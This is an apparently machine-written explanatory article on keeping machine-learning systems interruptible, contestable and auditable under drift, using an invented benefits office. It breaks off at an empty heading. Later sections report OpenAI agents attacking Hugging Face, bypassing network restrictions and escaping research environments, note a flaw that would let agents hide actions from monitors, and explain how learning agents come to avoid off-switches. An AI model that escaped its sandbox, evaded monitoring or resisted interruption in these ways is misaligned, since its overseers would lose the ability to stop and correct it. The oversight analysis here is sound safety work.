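# Interruptibility, contestability and auditability of machine-learning systems under drift

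## Drift, uncertainty and the three requirements

Interruptibility, contestability and auditability keep a machine-learning system correctable while an organisation is using it. A machine-learning system is a program that learns how to answer from past examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. The system is interruptible if its operators can pause, redirect, stop or override it in time and it cannot prevent them. It is contestable if a person affected by one of its decisions can challenge that decision before someone with the power to correct it. It is auditable if an authorised person can later reconstruct and verify what it did, with which version and on what inputs. The need for all three grows with drift, which is any change after approval that makes the system's past test results a poor guide to its present behaviour.

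### The benefits office

The example here is an invented benefits office whose model decides 10,000 claims a week, refusing 2,000 and granting the rest. At launch, 600 of these decisions are wrong, an error rate of 6%. The model refuses 100 people who qualify and pays 500 who do not. Staff can review 500 claims a week. The office has set a risk limit of 10%, the error rate above which the model may not keep deciding alone. The model gives each decision a confidence, an estimate of the probability that the decision is right. At launch, the confidences average 94%, which matches the share of decisions that are right.

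Then the legislature changes the eligibility rules, raising the savings ceiling for claimants with children and counting a partner's earnings for the first time. The same kinds of people still apply, using the same forms. But each week the model now gets 500 claims wrong that it would have decided correctly under the old rules. It refuses 140 people who have become eligible and pays 360 who no longer are. Total errors rise to 1,100 a week, or 11% of claims, and wrongful refusals rise from 100 to 240. The share of refusals that are wrong rises from one in twenty to about one in eight.

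The average confidence stays near 94% after the reform because a trained model computes its confidence from the claim alone, by a fixed function c(x). The weekly average is the sum of P(x)c(x) over all kinds of claim x, where P(x) is the share of claims of that kind. Neither term depends on the rules in force, so if the mix of claims stays the same, the average changes only by chance from week to week. Checking the model's outputs against the right answers would reveal the effect of the reform, since a random review of 500 claims would find about 30 errors in a week before it and about 55 in a week after it.

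### Kinds of drift

Let x stand for the facts on a claim and y for the right answer. The joint distribution P(x, y), which gives the frequency of every combination of the two, splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x)

P(x) is how common each kind of claim is. P(y|x) is how likely each answer is to be the right one for a claim of that kind. Kourouklidis (2023), in *A Model-Driven Engineering Approach for Monitoring ML Model Performance*, uses "dataset shift" for any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one the model meets later. The error rate of a model f depends on the same two factors:

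error rate = sum over x of P(x) × P(y ≠ f(x) | x)

Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose that at launch 8,000 of the weekly claims come from employees and 2,000 from the self-employed, and that the model errs on 4% of the first group and 14% of the second. That makes 320 plus 280 errors, the original 600. Several large employers then turn their staff into contractors, so that 7,000 of the 10,000 claims come from the self-employed. No rule has changed and the model's error rate within each group is the same, yet it now makes 120 plus 980 errors, again 1,100. Here a fall in average confidence would give a warning, provided the model was sufficiently less confident about the self-employed. If its confidence matched its accuracy in both groups, the average would fall from 94% to 89%.

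Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), so that the right answer for the same input changes, as in the reform of the eligibility rules. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, adds the condition that P(x) stays the same. It describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(y|x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe changes in medicine similar to the benefits reform, which they call definition-level shifts. One of their cases is the move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria, which replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction. This changed which patients count as having sepsis, although neither the patients' bodies nor the quality of the measurements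 had changed.

The joint distribution can also be split into P(y)P(x|y). A change in P(y) alone is then called label shift, or prior probability shift. Kourouklidis limits the term to cases where the answer causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. In the benefits office, the facts of a claim determine the right answer, so the first split is the natural one. The second split would suit fraud detection in the same office, because the fraud causes the odd-looking paperwork.

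These formulas sum over everyone, so they can hide a large change in one group. Suppose 500 of the weekly claimants are seasonal farm workers, and the tax authority switches from reporting their income monthly to reporting it yearly. The income field looks the same, but its values now mean something different, so P(y|x, g) changes only for this group g. Errors in the group rise from 30 to 230, nearly half of its claims. Across the whole office, errors rise from 600 to 800, or 8% of all claims, and the system stays within its risk limit.

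A system's own decisions can also shift its data. The distribution the office sees next year, P(x, y) at time t + 1, then depends on the model it ran at time t. If the model wrongly refuses many people who care for a relative, some of them will give up applying. Next year's claims will contain fewer carers, so a model retrained on those claims will have fewer examples of the cases it was getting wrong. The model can also affect the labels, because the office mostly learns the right answer for claims that somebody reviews a second time. Butler and colleagues give a medical example in which an institution's policy changes the data. If a health service widens lung-cancer screening, it finds some patients earlier, when they are less ill, and weight loss becomes less common among people with the diagnosis.

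Provider change differs in form because P(x, y) can stay the same while the supplier replaces f with another model f′. The old test results then describe a model that is no longer in use. In the benefits office, this happens when the supplier of a rented language model that reads scanned letters swaps in a newer one under the same product name. If the rented model feeds a second model that makes the decision, the swap shifts the second model's inputs. A related case is a change in the task itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates this with hospital robots, where a delivery robot meets a different distribution from a cleaning robot in the same building. The same would apply if the office began using its eligibility model to pick claims for fraud inspection.

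The categories are less tidy in practice than in the formulas. Terms vary, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the arrival of classes absent from training, which in the office would be a new type of benefit. Several components also often shift at once. Butler and colleagues think this happens more often than not in healthcare, and an office that changes its rules will usually change who applies as well.

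A more basic difficulty arises with inputs that never occurred before. Suppose the state creates a new residence status and its holders begin to claim. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition cannot determine whether the right answer for such claims has changed. The old data fix P(y|x) only where old inputs occurred. Outside that range any value fits the data equally well, so the average difference between old and new answers over the new inputs is arbitrary and cannot be estimated from samples. Chen and Xia instead match old inputs with new ones by minimising the total distance between partners, plus a penalty that makes the best matching unique, and then compare the right answers across the matched pairs. This reduces to the usual definition when the inputs have not shifted and the penalty is zero. The method requires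 a measure of how near claims are to each other, and whether the new status-holders are more like students or pensioners is partly a matter of judgement.

The formulas also do not identify the cause. In a fictional case from Butler and colleagues, a sepsis model works at one hospital and fails at another. The distribution of inputs differs between the two, so the investigators try the standard correction, which gives more weight to training cases that resemble the new patients. Performance barely improves, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that records the same patient differently. The proper remedy is to calibrate the measurements. An office that finds errors rising among the self-employed must likewise choose between retraining the model, correcting a data feed and reading the new regulations.

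### Noise and missing knowledge

Two claimants submit identical forms, but one lives with her partner and the other has separated, which the form does not record. Only one of them is eligible, and no number of past claims would show which. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or noise. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating uncertainty in classification, describes it as the uncertainty left to someone who knew the true P(y|x) perfectly. Epistemic uncertainty is the lack of that knowledge. A model trained on claims from only four beekeepers has a great deal of it about a fifth, and more examples would reduce it. *JUCAL* points out that measuring additional features can reduce noise too, although it is often called "irreducible". In this example, adding a question about whether the claimant lives with a partner would be enough.

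Drift increases epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) classes domain shift as epistemic because the doubt is about whether the training data are still informative where the model is used. *Epistemic Errors of Imperfect Multitask Learners When Distributions Shift* (2025) proves an upper bound on epistemic error that depends on the extent of the shift, as well as on data scarcity, restrictions on the model and variability among tasks. Drift can also change the noise. If more claims arrive without payslips, the average claim becomes harder for anyone to decide.

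The evidence is mixed on whether the model's own estimates reflect the increase. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) took a model trained on one group of patients and ran it on 300 patients from another. Estimated epistemic uncertainty was higher for all three quantities the model forecast, by a factor of 1.34 for a dementia rating, 1.21 for a test of mental state and 1.47 for the volume of the hippocampus. The noise estimates hardly changed, with factors of 1.06, 0.98 and 1.09. Theory predicts this pattern, but the result comes from one pair of patient groups. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tested a method designed to separate the two kinds of uncertainty and found that both estimates rose under shift, when only the epistemic one should have. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) gives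 a reason for modest expectations. Any estimate of noise has to rely on the classifier's own distribution, which is most likely wrong, and estimating how wrong it is would require the true distribution, which nobody has.

The benefits reform is worse than either experiment because the claims look familiar. Both estimates, like the confidence, are functions of x, so they don't change. Real ignorance about the 500 affected claims has risen sharply because the old rules no longer decide them, but nothing in the inputs shows this. At launch the model was calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matched its accuracy. It now gives 94% confidence and is right 89% of the time.

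### Who acts, when and on what

If the model's signals can stay flat while its errors nearly double, correction has to come from people and procedures around it. Under the three requirements, different people do that work at different times.

| Requirement | Who acts | When | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interruptibility | The operator: the person or team responsible for running the system | During operation | The running system and the decisions it is about to make |
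| Contestability | The decision subject: the person about whom the system made a decision | After a decision | That one decision |
| Auditability | An auditor or other authorised person | At any later time | The record of what the system did, including the version and the inputs |

A mother whom the model refuses under the savings ceiling that applied before the reform may well know the new ceiling and her own balance, so she can see the mistake at once. But she cannot know about the 239 other wrongful refusals that week. The operator can stop the model for everyone, but has no reason to while its confidence scores look normal, unless reviews or complaints provide some correct answers. An auditor who arrives a year later needs both the model version and the rules in force on the day of each decision, since the same refusal may have been right in March and wrong in April.

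Interruptibility, contestability and auditability are properties of the whole control structure, meaning the monitors, thresholds, switches, records, procedures and people that can change or reverse what a model does. If the benefits model were copied to a second office with no logs, no appeals officer and no trained staff, the model would be identical, but the second office's system would have none of the three properties.

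A switch may stop the model in a second, but 10,000 claims still arrive that week and staff can handle only 500. Without a fallback (a procedure that takes over when the model stops), the other 9,500 people wait for a decision. This is hardly a safe state, meaning a condition the office can leave the system in without causing further harm. If a quarter of the 2,000 refused claimants challenge their refusals, those 500 challenges use up the entire review capacity, which the operator was also counting on in case of a stop. Being able to inspect every calculation in the model is of little use to an auditor if the office did not keep the claim that went into it.

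The model still affects whether the requirements are met. A model that could disable its own switch would defeat interruptibility whatever the office's procedures, and one that gives varying answers to the same input makes reconstruction harder. Tests of the model alone can therefore show that a requirement fails, but not that it holds.

The three terms come from separate traditions, which partly explains why people seldom discuss them together. Interruptibility comes from the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers worried that such a program might learn to avoid its own off-switch. Contestability comes partly from administrative law, which provides rights to a hearing, to reasons and to an appeal, and partly from design research on how to build systems that people can challenge. Auditability comes from financial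 auditing, in which an outsider traces a figure in the accounts back to the original voucher, and from safety auditing, which checks an organisation's records and practice against its safety requirements.

### When the European duties begin

Parts of these requirements are becoming law in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires logging and human oversight, among other duties, for uses of AI it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists certain systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, and gives an application for a public benefit as an example of a decision where unfair treatment may be hard to assess.

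These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include deciding eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. The recitals cite late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 20 November 2026, gives the same two dates and advises companies not to plan on a further extension, since the legislature did not tie the dates to the publication of standards.

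Systems already in service have longer to comply. Under the amended Act, the rules apply to a high-risk system that was in use before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that launched its model before December 2027 could therefore have until August 2030. A reform of the eligibility rules would not bring the duties forward, even though it raises the error rate from 6% to 11%, because it does not change the model's design. The duties might apply earlier if the supplier replaces the model and the change counts as significant.

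## Interruptibility: stopping a running system safely

An operator who learns that the benefits model now gets 11% of claims wrong can do several things short of switching it off. These options differ in which parts of the system keep running and what happens to the decisions it has already made.

| Form | What the operator does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Halts the system for a time and keeps its place in the work | The model stops for an afternoon while staff read the new regulations, then takes the next claim |
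| Overriding one output | Replaces a single decision | A caseworker turns one refusal into a grant |
| Redirecting | Gives the running system a different task or instruction | The model sorts claims by type for staff and no longer decides them |
| Throttling | Limits how much the system does | The model decides 500 claims a week, as many as staff can check |
| Isolating | Cuts the system's links to other systems | The model still scores claims but cannot reach the payment service |
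| Terminating | Ends the run for good | The office withdraws the model |
| Undoing | Reverses what the system has already done | The office cancels refusals issued since the reform and pays the arrears |

Withdrawing the model does not reverse the refusals it has already issued. Full interruptibility for a system that acts on the world therefore includes being able to reverse its actions as well as stop it, and the system must be unable to tamper with either control.

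### Temporary interventions

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses "intervention" in a narrower sense, for an exceptional change that lapses after a set time, a set event or a single case. The system stays active in the background and then takes over again. He ranks such interventions in six levels by the amount of planning they demand, and the ranking carries over easily to benefit claims:

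- Level 1: a caseworker rejects a decision and lets the model try again when a missing payslip arrives.
- Level 2: she changes the decision herself.
- Level 3: she changes the data or the rule behind it for that claim, for example by entering the new savings ceiling.
- Level 4: she varies the ceiling to see how the model responds, and so learns something about it.
- Level 5: she changes the treatment of a class of future claims, such as all those from parents.
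- Level 6: she does this where several decisions depend on one another, as when a housing benefit uses the same income figure.

Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions. He has not tested them on users.

Herrmann argues for building in options other than an emergency stop because people misuse the stop when it is all they have. Some lorry drivers switch off their brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in set off unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended the assistant for a preset time, and signalled when it came back on, would remove that risk. Operators may also put off using an emergency stop because restarting is slow and costly. Herrmann distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which is a lasting change to the system, and treats frequent similar interventions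 as a sign that the system needs reconfiguring.

But the automatic return is a weakness under drift. It suits the brake assistant because the lorry soon passes the motorway entrance. The reform of the eligibility rules is permanent, so a suspension that lapsed after a week would return the claims to a model that still applies the repealed rules. In such a case, the suspension must last until the model is repaired.

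### The parts of a working stop

Suppose the benefits office wants to be able to move claims off its model within a day. It needs a trigger, an event that obliges somebody to act. One trigger could be a review that finds an error rate above the 10% risk limit, although statistics must determine how many claims the office has to check before it can trust that finding. The trigger must be definite enough that staff can quickly agree whether it has occurred.

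Somebody also needs the authority to stop the system. If the person on duty must get consent from a director who is on holiday, the office has no working way to stop it, whatever the software can do. The same is true if a false alarm would damage the career of the person on duty.

The switch has to be outside the system it governs. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two international standards bodies also known as ISO/IEC TS 8200, treats a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the AI work and another that controls it. It describes a system as out of control when it can no longer receive or carry out feasible instructions, for instance because communication has failed. A switch that works by sending the model a request would fail in exactly that condition. The office does better to put its switch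 in the service that releases letters and payments, where it works even if the model is not responding. (Whether a system that learns may come to avoid interruption is a further problem.)

A maximum delay specifies how quickly a system must be stopped. After the reform, the model wrongly refuses 240 people a week, so each day between the trigger and the stop adds about 34 wrongful refusals. OpenAI adopted limits of this kind in August 2026, after its agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that if the teams responsible cannot then establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they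 must pause the run immediately.

A stopped system should enter a safe state, and a fallback usually takes over its work. Under ISO/IEC's strict definition, a safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences, and any uncertain state counts as unsafe. A system can still fail without being unsafe. In ISO/IEC's example, a system wrongly predicts that a borrower will not repay and blocks the loan, which is a failure but does not put the system in an unsafe state. That may be fair for a loan, but if the applicant needs the money for this week's food, blocking the payment is itself an unwanted consequence, which a definition of safety that covers only the machine would miss.

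Last, the office should write its condition for restarting before it stops anything, because pressure to resume grows with the backlog. For the reform, the condition might be that the model has learned the new rules, that its error rate on freshly reviewed claims is below 10%, and that a named official has approved the restart in writing. The restart can also be gradual. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes a design in which engineers release each safety update to part of a fleet first, watch for new errors, and return to the previous version if they find any. Every version has an identifier, and the design limits how long a rollback may take to reach all the machines.

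### Handing over control

Stopping the model and putting staff in charge are separate acts. ISO/IEC define transfer of control as a handover of "control points", the switches, functions and signals through which somebody can act on the system. One controller releases them (disengagement) and another takes them over (engagement). If the benefits model disengages on Friday evening and staff engage on Monday morning, nobody is responsible for the weekend's claims. If both are in control at once, some claimants may receive two different decisions.

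The specification defines the cost of control as the resources spent, such as time, energy and material, plus any external effects. It treats the cost of transferring control as a separate estimate. Ideally, a transfer barely interrupts either side and stays within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity. Designers should plan the handover to reduce the uncertainty that can arise on both sides. In the office, the cost would include reopening half-finished claims, working out why the model had flagged them, and retraining staff who had not decided a full claim for a year. A failed handover adds to the cost because the system may have to return to its original state and try again. ISO/IEC also warn that a change of state can have irreversible side effects.

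On this account, a system is controllable if it can represent its state to the controller and can accept and carry out instructions. The drifted benefits model usefully meets only the second condition. It stops on command, but the reform left its average confidence unchanged, so an operator who watched only that figure would never send the command.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 is guidance, but Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will be binding for high-risk systems once the postponed duties apply. The article requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button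 or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties cover several parts of a working stop, but Article 14 sets no maximum delay, does not define a safe state, and does not expressly require a fallback with enough staff to run it.

### When the stop itself does harm

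After a full stop, the benefits office's backlog grows by 9,500 claims a week and reaches 38,000 in four weeks. Staff can process 500 claims a week, so they would need 76 weeks to clear the backlog even if nobody else applied.

How much harm this does depends on who is waiting. Under the new rules 7,380 of the weekly claimants are eligible: the 7,140 whom the drifted model rightly pays and the 240 whom it wrongly refuses. The other 2,620 are not. Assume that staff always decide correctly and pick their 500 claims at random from those open to them. One week then looks like this:

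| What the office does | Eligible people refused or waiting | Ineligible people paid |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides everything; staff recheck 500 refusals | 180 refused | 860 |
| The model may grant but not refuse; staff decide 500 of the other 2,000 claims and the rest wait | 180 waiting | 860 |
| The same, but the rest receive provisional payment | 0 | 2,180 |
| Full stop; staff decide 500 claims and the rest wait | about 7,010 waiting | 0 |
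| Full stop; the rest receive provisional payment | 0 | about 2,490 |

A full stop with delay prevents 240 wrongful refusals and 860 wrongful payments but makes about 7,000 eligible people wait. That may be acceptable for a two-day stop, since a repaired model could clear the queue quickly. If the stop lasted two months, some of those waiting would fall behind on their rent, and paying them later would not reverse any evictions.

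Provisional payment protects every eligible claimant, but it pays nearly three times as many ineligible people as the drifted model does. It can also cause a less obvious harm. If the office reclaims the money, about 2,490 people a week fall into debt, many of them after spending what they received in good faith. The office could write the money off, but a legislature or a minister has to make that decision before the emergency.

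Rolling back to an older model does not help when the reform caused the errors, because every earlier version learned from decisions under the old rules and would make much the same mistakes. If a supplier's new version caused the errors, returning to the old one restores the old error rate, provided the supplier still offers it. The operator therefore needs at least a rough idea of the cause before choosing a fallback.

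The partial stop in the second row prevents the model only from issuing refusals. It leaves 180 eligible people waiting, compared with 7,010 under a full stop with delay, although 1,320 ineligible people also go without an answer. But it does not meet the risk limit, because 860 of the 8,000 grants the model still makes each week (10.75%) are wrong. The limit counts a wrongful payment and a wrongful refusal as equal errors, so it rules out what may well be the least harmful option.

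### The Cruise collision

A system can also choose a safe state that is wrong for the situation. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' suspension order, the car travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles an hour before it stopped again.

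In the recall report it filed with the federal road-safety regulator the following month, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and ordered the car to pull out of traffic. The car was designed to do this because other vehicles may hit a car stopped in a traffic lane, and it is a sensible response to a minor side impact. With a person under the car, however, the only safe response was to stay still.

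The Department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information by at first showing officials only the video up to the first stop. Cruise disputed that account. Within days Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change their behaviour after a collision. In 2024 it agreed to a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete reports to the federal regulator. It also admitted in an agreement with prosecutors to submitting a false report, and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

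The case is a reason to choose a safe state that depends on as little interpretation as possible. When a car has hit something it cannot identify, there is good reason to keep it where it is until a person has looked. The drawback is that some of those cars will block a junction or an ambulance.

### Fail-closed and fail-open

When a safeguard breaks down or cannot produce a decision, a fail-closed system blocks the action and a fail-open system lets it proceed. For example, a bank vault should stay locked in a power cut, while a fire exit should unlock.

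Malomgré and Simoens give an example of a fail-closed policy for AI. One component proposes an action, a separate "safety oracle" scores it, and an enforcement layer decides whether it may go ahead. If the score is too uncertain, or auditors have examined too few similar cases, the enforcement layer blocks the action or halts the system and sends the case for checking. In their hospital scenario, a patient reports a possible side effect and asks whether to keep taking a medicine. Few earlier checks cover such advice, so the software is not allowed to answer on its own. Malomgré and Simoens show that the design runs in two scenarios, but acknowledge that they do not yet have empirical evidence for every intended use. The policy also depends on a clinician answering soon, because the patient has to take or skip the next dose in the meantime.

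Which default is right depends on how likely the action is to be wrong and on the harm of each mistake. If p is the probability that the action is wrong, blocking does less expected harm when

p × (harm of a wrong action) > (1 − p) × (harm of blocking a right action)

Suppose the benefits model fails completely and the office knows nothing about any particular claim, except that 26% of claimants are ineligible. Paying everyone then does less harm than paying no one, unless a wrongful payment is more than about 2.8 times as bad as withholding a rightful one. For an order to delete the claims archive, waiting does less harm than acting, because the loss is permanent and a delay does little harm.

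The term "fail-closed" is ambiguous unless it is clear which action the gate blocks when it fails. A gate that blocks payments and a gate that blocks refusals can both be called fail-closed, but their failures have opposite effects on a claimant.

### Stopping an agent in the middle of a task

An AI agent is a program in which a model plans a task and carries it out by calling tools such as databases, browsers and payment services. Suppose the benefits office lets an agent collect documents, correct records and order payments. Halfway through a batch, a supervisor withdraws its permission to pay.

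Whether withdrawing an agent's permissions has any effect depends on when the system checks them. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for authorising every tool call separately instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. If a payment service accepts such a credential until midnight, the agent can keep making payments after the withdrawal, whereas a check outside the agent on each call would block the next payment. The withdrawal also has to reach any sub-agents the agent has started, which may hold their own credentials. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and named the enforcement of permissions at run time as one of the main remaining gaps.

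Revocation can leave a job half done. The agent may have removed a claimant's old bank details but not yet entered the new ones, leaving no account for her next payment. Databases avoid this with atomic operations, which take effect completely or not at all. An agent that works across several organisations' systems rarely has that guarantee, so its operator needs to know where in a task it can stop safely.

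Graduated containment gives the operator steps between tolerating an agent that behaves oddly and terminating it. The operator might first limit the agent to ten calls a minute, then remove its access to payments, then let it read records but not change them, then cut it off from every other system, and finally terminate it. Because the early steps disrupt little, the operator can take them on weak evidence. But they also leave a harmful agent running for longer, so the operator must be free to terminate it immediately.

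The system records how to reverse each action and groups related actions so that the operator can undo them together. If the agent changed an income figure, recalculated an award and updated the payment schedule, one command restores all three in reverse order. Undoing only the first would leave an award that doesn't match the recorded income. The office cannot recall a posted letter and can only send another one, so it makes sense to leave irreversible actions until the end of the group and check the other actions first. The undo command must also work without the agent, because the operator may have already terminated it.

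### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

OpenAI applied several of these measures to its own models in September 2026. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes the company's incident report, an agent in a training run on 20 September found a gap in the network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have no access to the live internet. In its safety case, its argument that the run was safe, the company had assumed that the model could not reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

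The monitoring produced an alert, but the run did not halt automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Somebody stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. The August rule, which gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, appears to cover this run, since it applied to training with tools for models above a set level of capability. The automatic switch had in effect failed open, and the human authority meant to back it up was unclear. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

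OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, defining "tool use" broadly. It would restart only after confirming that the gap was closed and doing further red-teaming, which means attacking its own defences to find weaknesses. It permanently abandoned the model involved, even though the training signal had already penalised the behaviour correctly.

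OpenAI paused frontier model training for 11 days over security concerns. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own configuration, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these problems, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company now bars internet access.

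OpenAI's known losses from the September pause are therefore 11 days' work on the most capable models and the model it gave up. In describing the earlier pause and security work that summer, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring also uses computing power continuously, which Help Net Security put at an estimated 20% on top of what the monitored models use to run.

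Most of this account comes from OpenAI, which also judged whether its own restart condition was met. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out harder routes. Three weeks after the restart, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. The Straits Times reports that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had since patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

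## What interruption does to a system that learns

The benefits model does not learn while it runs, so stopping it leaves it unchanged. A reinforcement-learning agent, which learns from rewards, can keep learning while people supervise it, and every interruption then becomes part of the data it learns from. If interruptions usually reduce its reward, it may learn to avoid the places where they happen, or to disable the button that interrupts it.

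Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, illustrate the problem with a warehouse robot. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But half the time it rains, and the operator shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so the robot earns nothing. The robot therefore has more reason to stay indoors and sort. The operator only wanted to get the robot out of the rain, but has in effect changed its task.

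### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong separate the policy an agent learns from the one it follows. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Let π be the agent's own policy and π_INT the one that operators impose during an interruption, such as standing still. After a history h, the agent takes action a with probability

θI(h) × π_INT(a|h) + (1 − θI(h)) × π(a|h)

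I(h) marks the situations that call for an interruption, such as when an operator has just pressed the button. θ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. The policy π is safely interruptible if, for any choice of I and π_INT, θ can rise to 1 on some schedule while π still becomes as good, in the long run, as the best policy for an agent that nobody interrupts. The agent should eventually act as if nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before.

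θ has to start below 1 because an agent that people stop every time at the same place never finds out what lies beyond it. One schedule that works is θ = 1 − c/√n, where n counts the agent's visits to a situation and c is at most 1. With c = 1, the button fails one time in ten at the hundredth visit and one time in a hundred at the ten-thousandth. A smaller c makes failures rarer but slows exploration. This is an awkward property in a safety device. Operators can avoid it by training the agent first and adding the button afterwards, but the agent must then have finished learning before it goes into use.

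### Q-learning and Sarsa

Suppose an agent in a corridor can take a side route worth 7 or walk up to a doorway with a reward of 10 beyond it. Half the time, an overseer makes the agent turn back at the threshold, for a reward of 0. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods that both keep a table of values Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the old value part of the way towards a target:

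- Q-learning: reward + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′ available next
- Sarsa: reward + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount on later rewards, which in this example is close enough to 1 to ignore. At the doorway, going through is worth 10 and turning back is worth 0. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values the walk to the doorway at 10 however often the overseer intervenes. Sarsa uses the value of the action actually taken, which averages 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Since 5 is less than the side route's 7, the Sarsa agent takes the side route and so avoids the overseer.

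This works only if the interruption counts as one of the agent's own actions, which the overseer forces it to take. If the overseer instead shuts the door as the agent steps forward, "go through" itself yields a reward of 0 half the time, so Q-learning also values it at 5. The warehouse robot has this problem because the shutdowns look to it like part of the task. Sarsa needs only a small change. Orseau and Armstrong's "Safe Sarsa" computes its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even when the overseer forced a different one.

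Safe interruptibility can reduce the reward an agent collects. While the overseer keeps turning it back, the Q-learning agent collects an average reward of 5 per trip, although the side route would yield 7. Orseau and Armstrong prove that the policy that collects the most reward under interruption is, in general, not safely interruptible.

Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are less well understood. Much of the reinforcement learning applied to language models descends from them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test environments, classes them with Sarsa as not safely interruptible, though a simple change sometimes fixes this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) covers systems in which operators can interrupt each agent separately, and warns that this may change the joint policy that a central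 server learns for all of them.

### What drift does to the guarantee

The proof for Q-learning requires a finite, fixed environment in which the agent can get from any situation to any other. The agent must try every action in every situation infinitely often, but explore less over time so that it settles on the best action. The step size, which is how far each new experience moves the old value, must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the step sizes add up to infinity.

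Drift violates the first of these conditions, and the shrinking step size then slows the agent's recovery. If the reward beyond the doorway falls from 10 to 4 after 1,000 trips, an agent whose estimate is the plain average of all its trips needs another 1,000 before that estimate drops to 7, the value of the side route. With a constant step size of 0.1, it would need only seven. But a constant step size breaks the conditions of the proof, because the estimates never settle. Fading exploration is also a problem, because an agent that has stopped trying the side route will not find out if that route improves.

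Orseau and Armstrong say the real difficulty is with agents that keep adapting to a changing environment, but their theorem for Q-learning does not cover that case. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. That result holds in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, which would include environments that change according to a rule.

Their definition also assumes that the reward function is correct, so an interruption gives the agent no information about its task. That assumption may be false after drift. The overseer may be turning the agent back because the floor beyond the doorway has become unsafe, which the rewards don't reflect. An agent that learns as if the interruptions had never happened then ignores the best evidence it has.

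### The off-switch game

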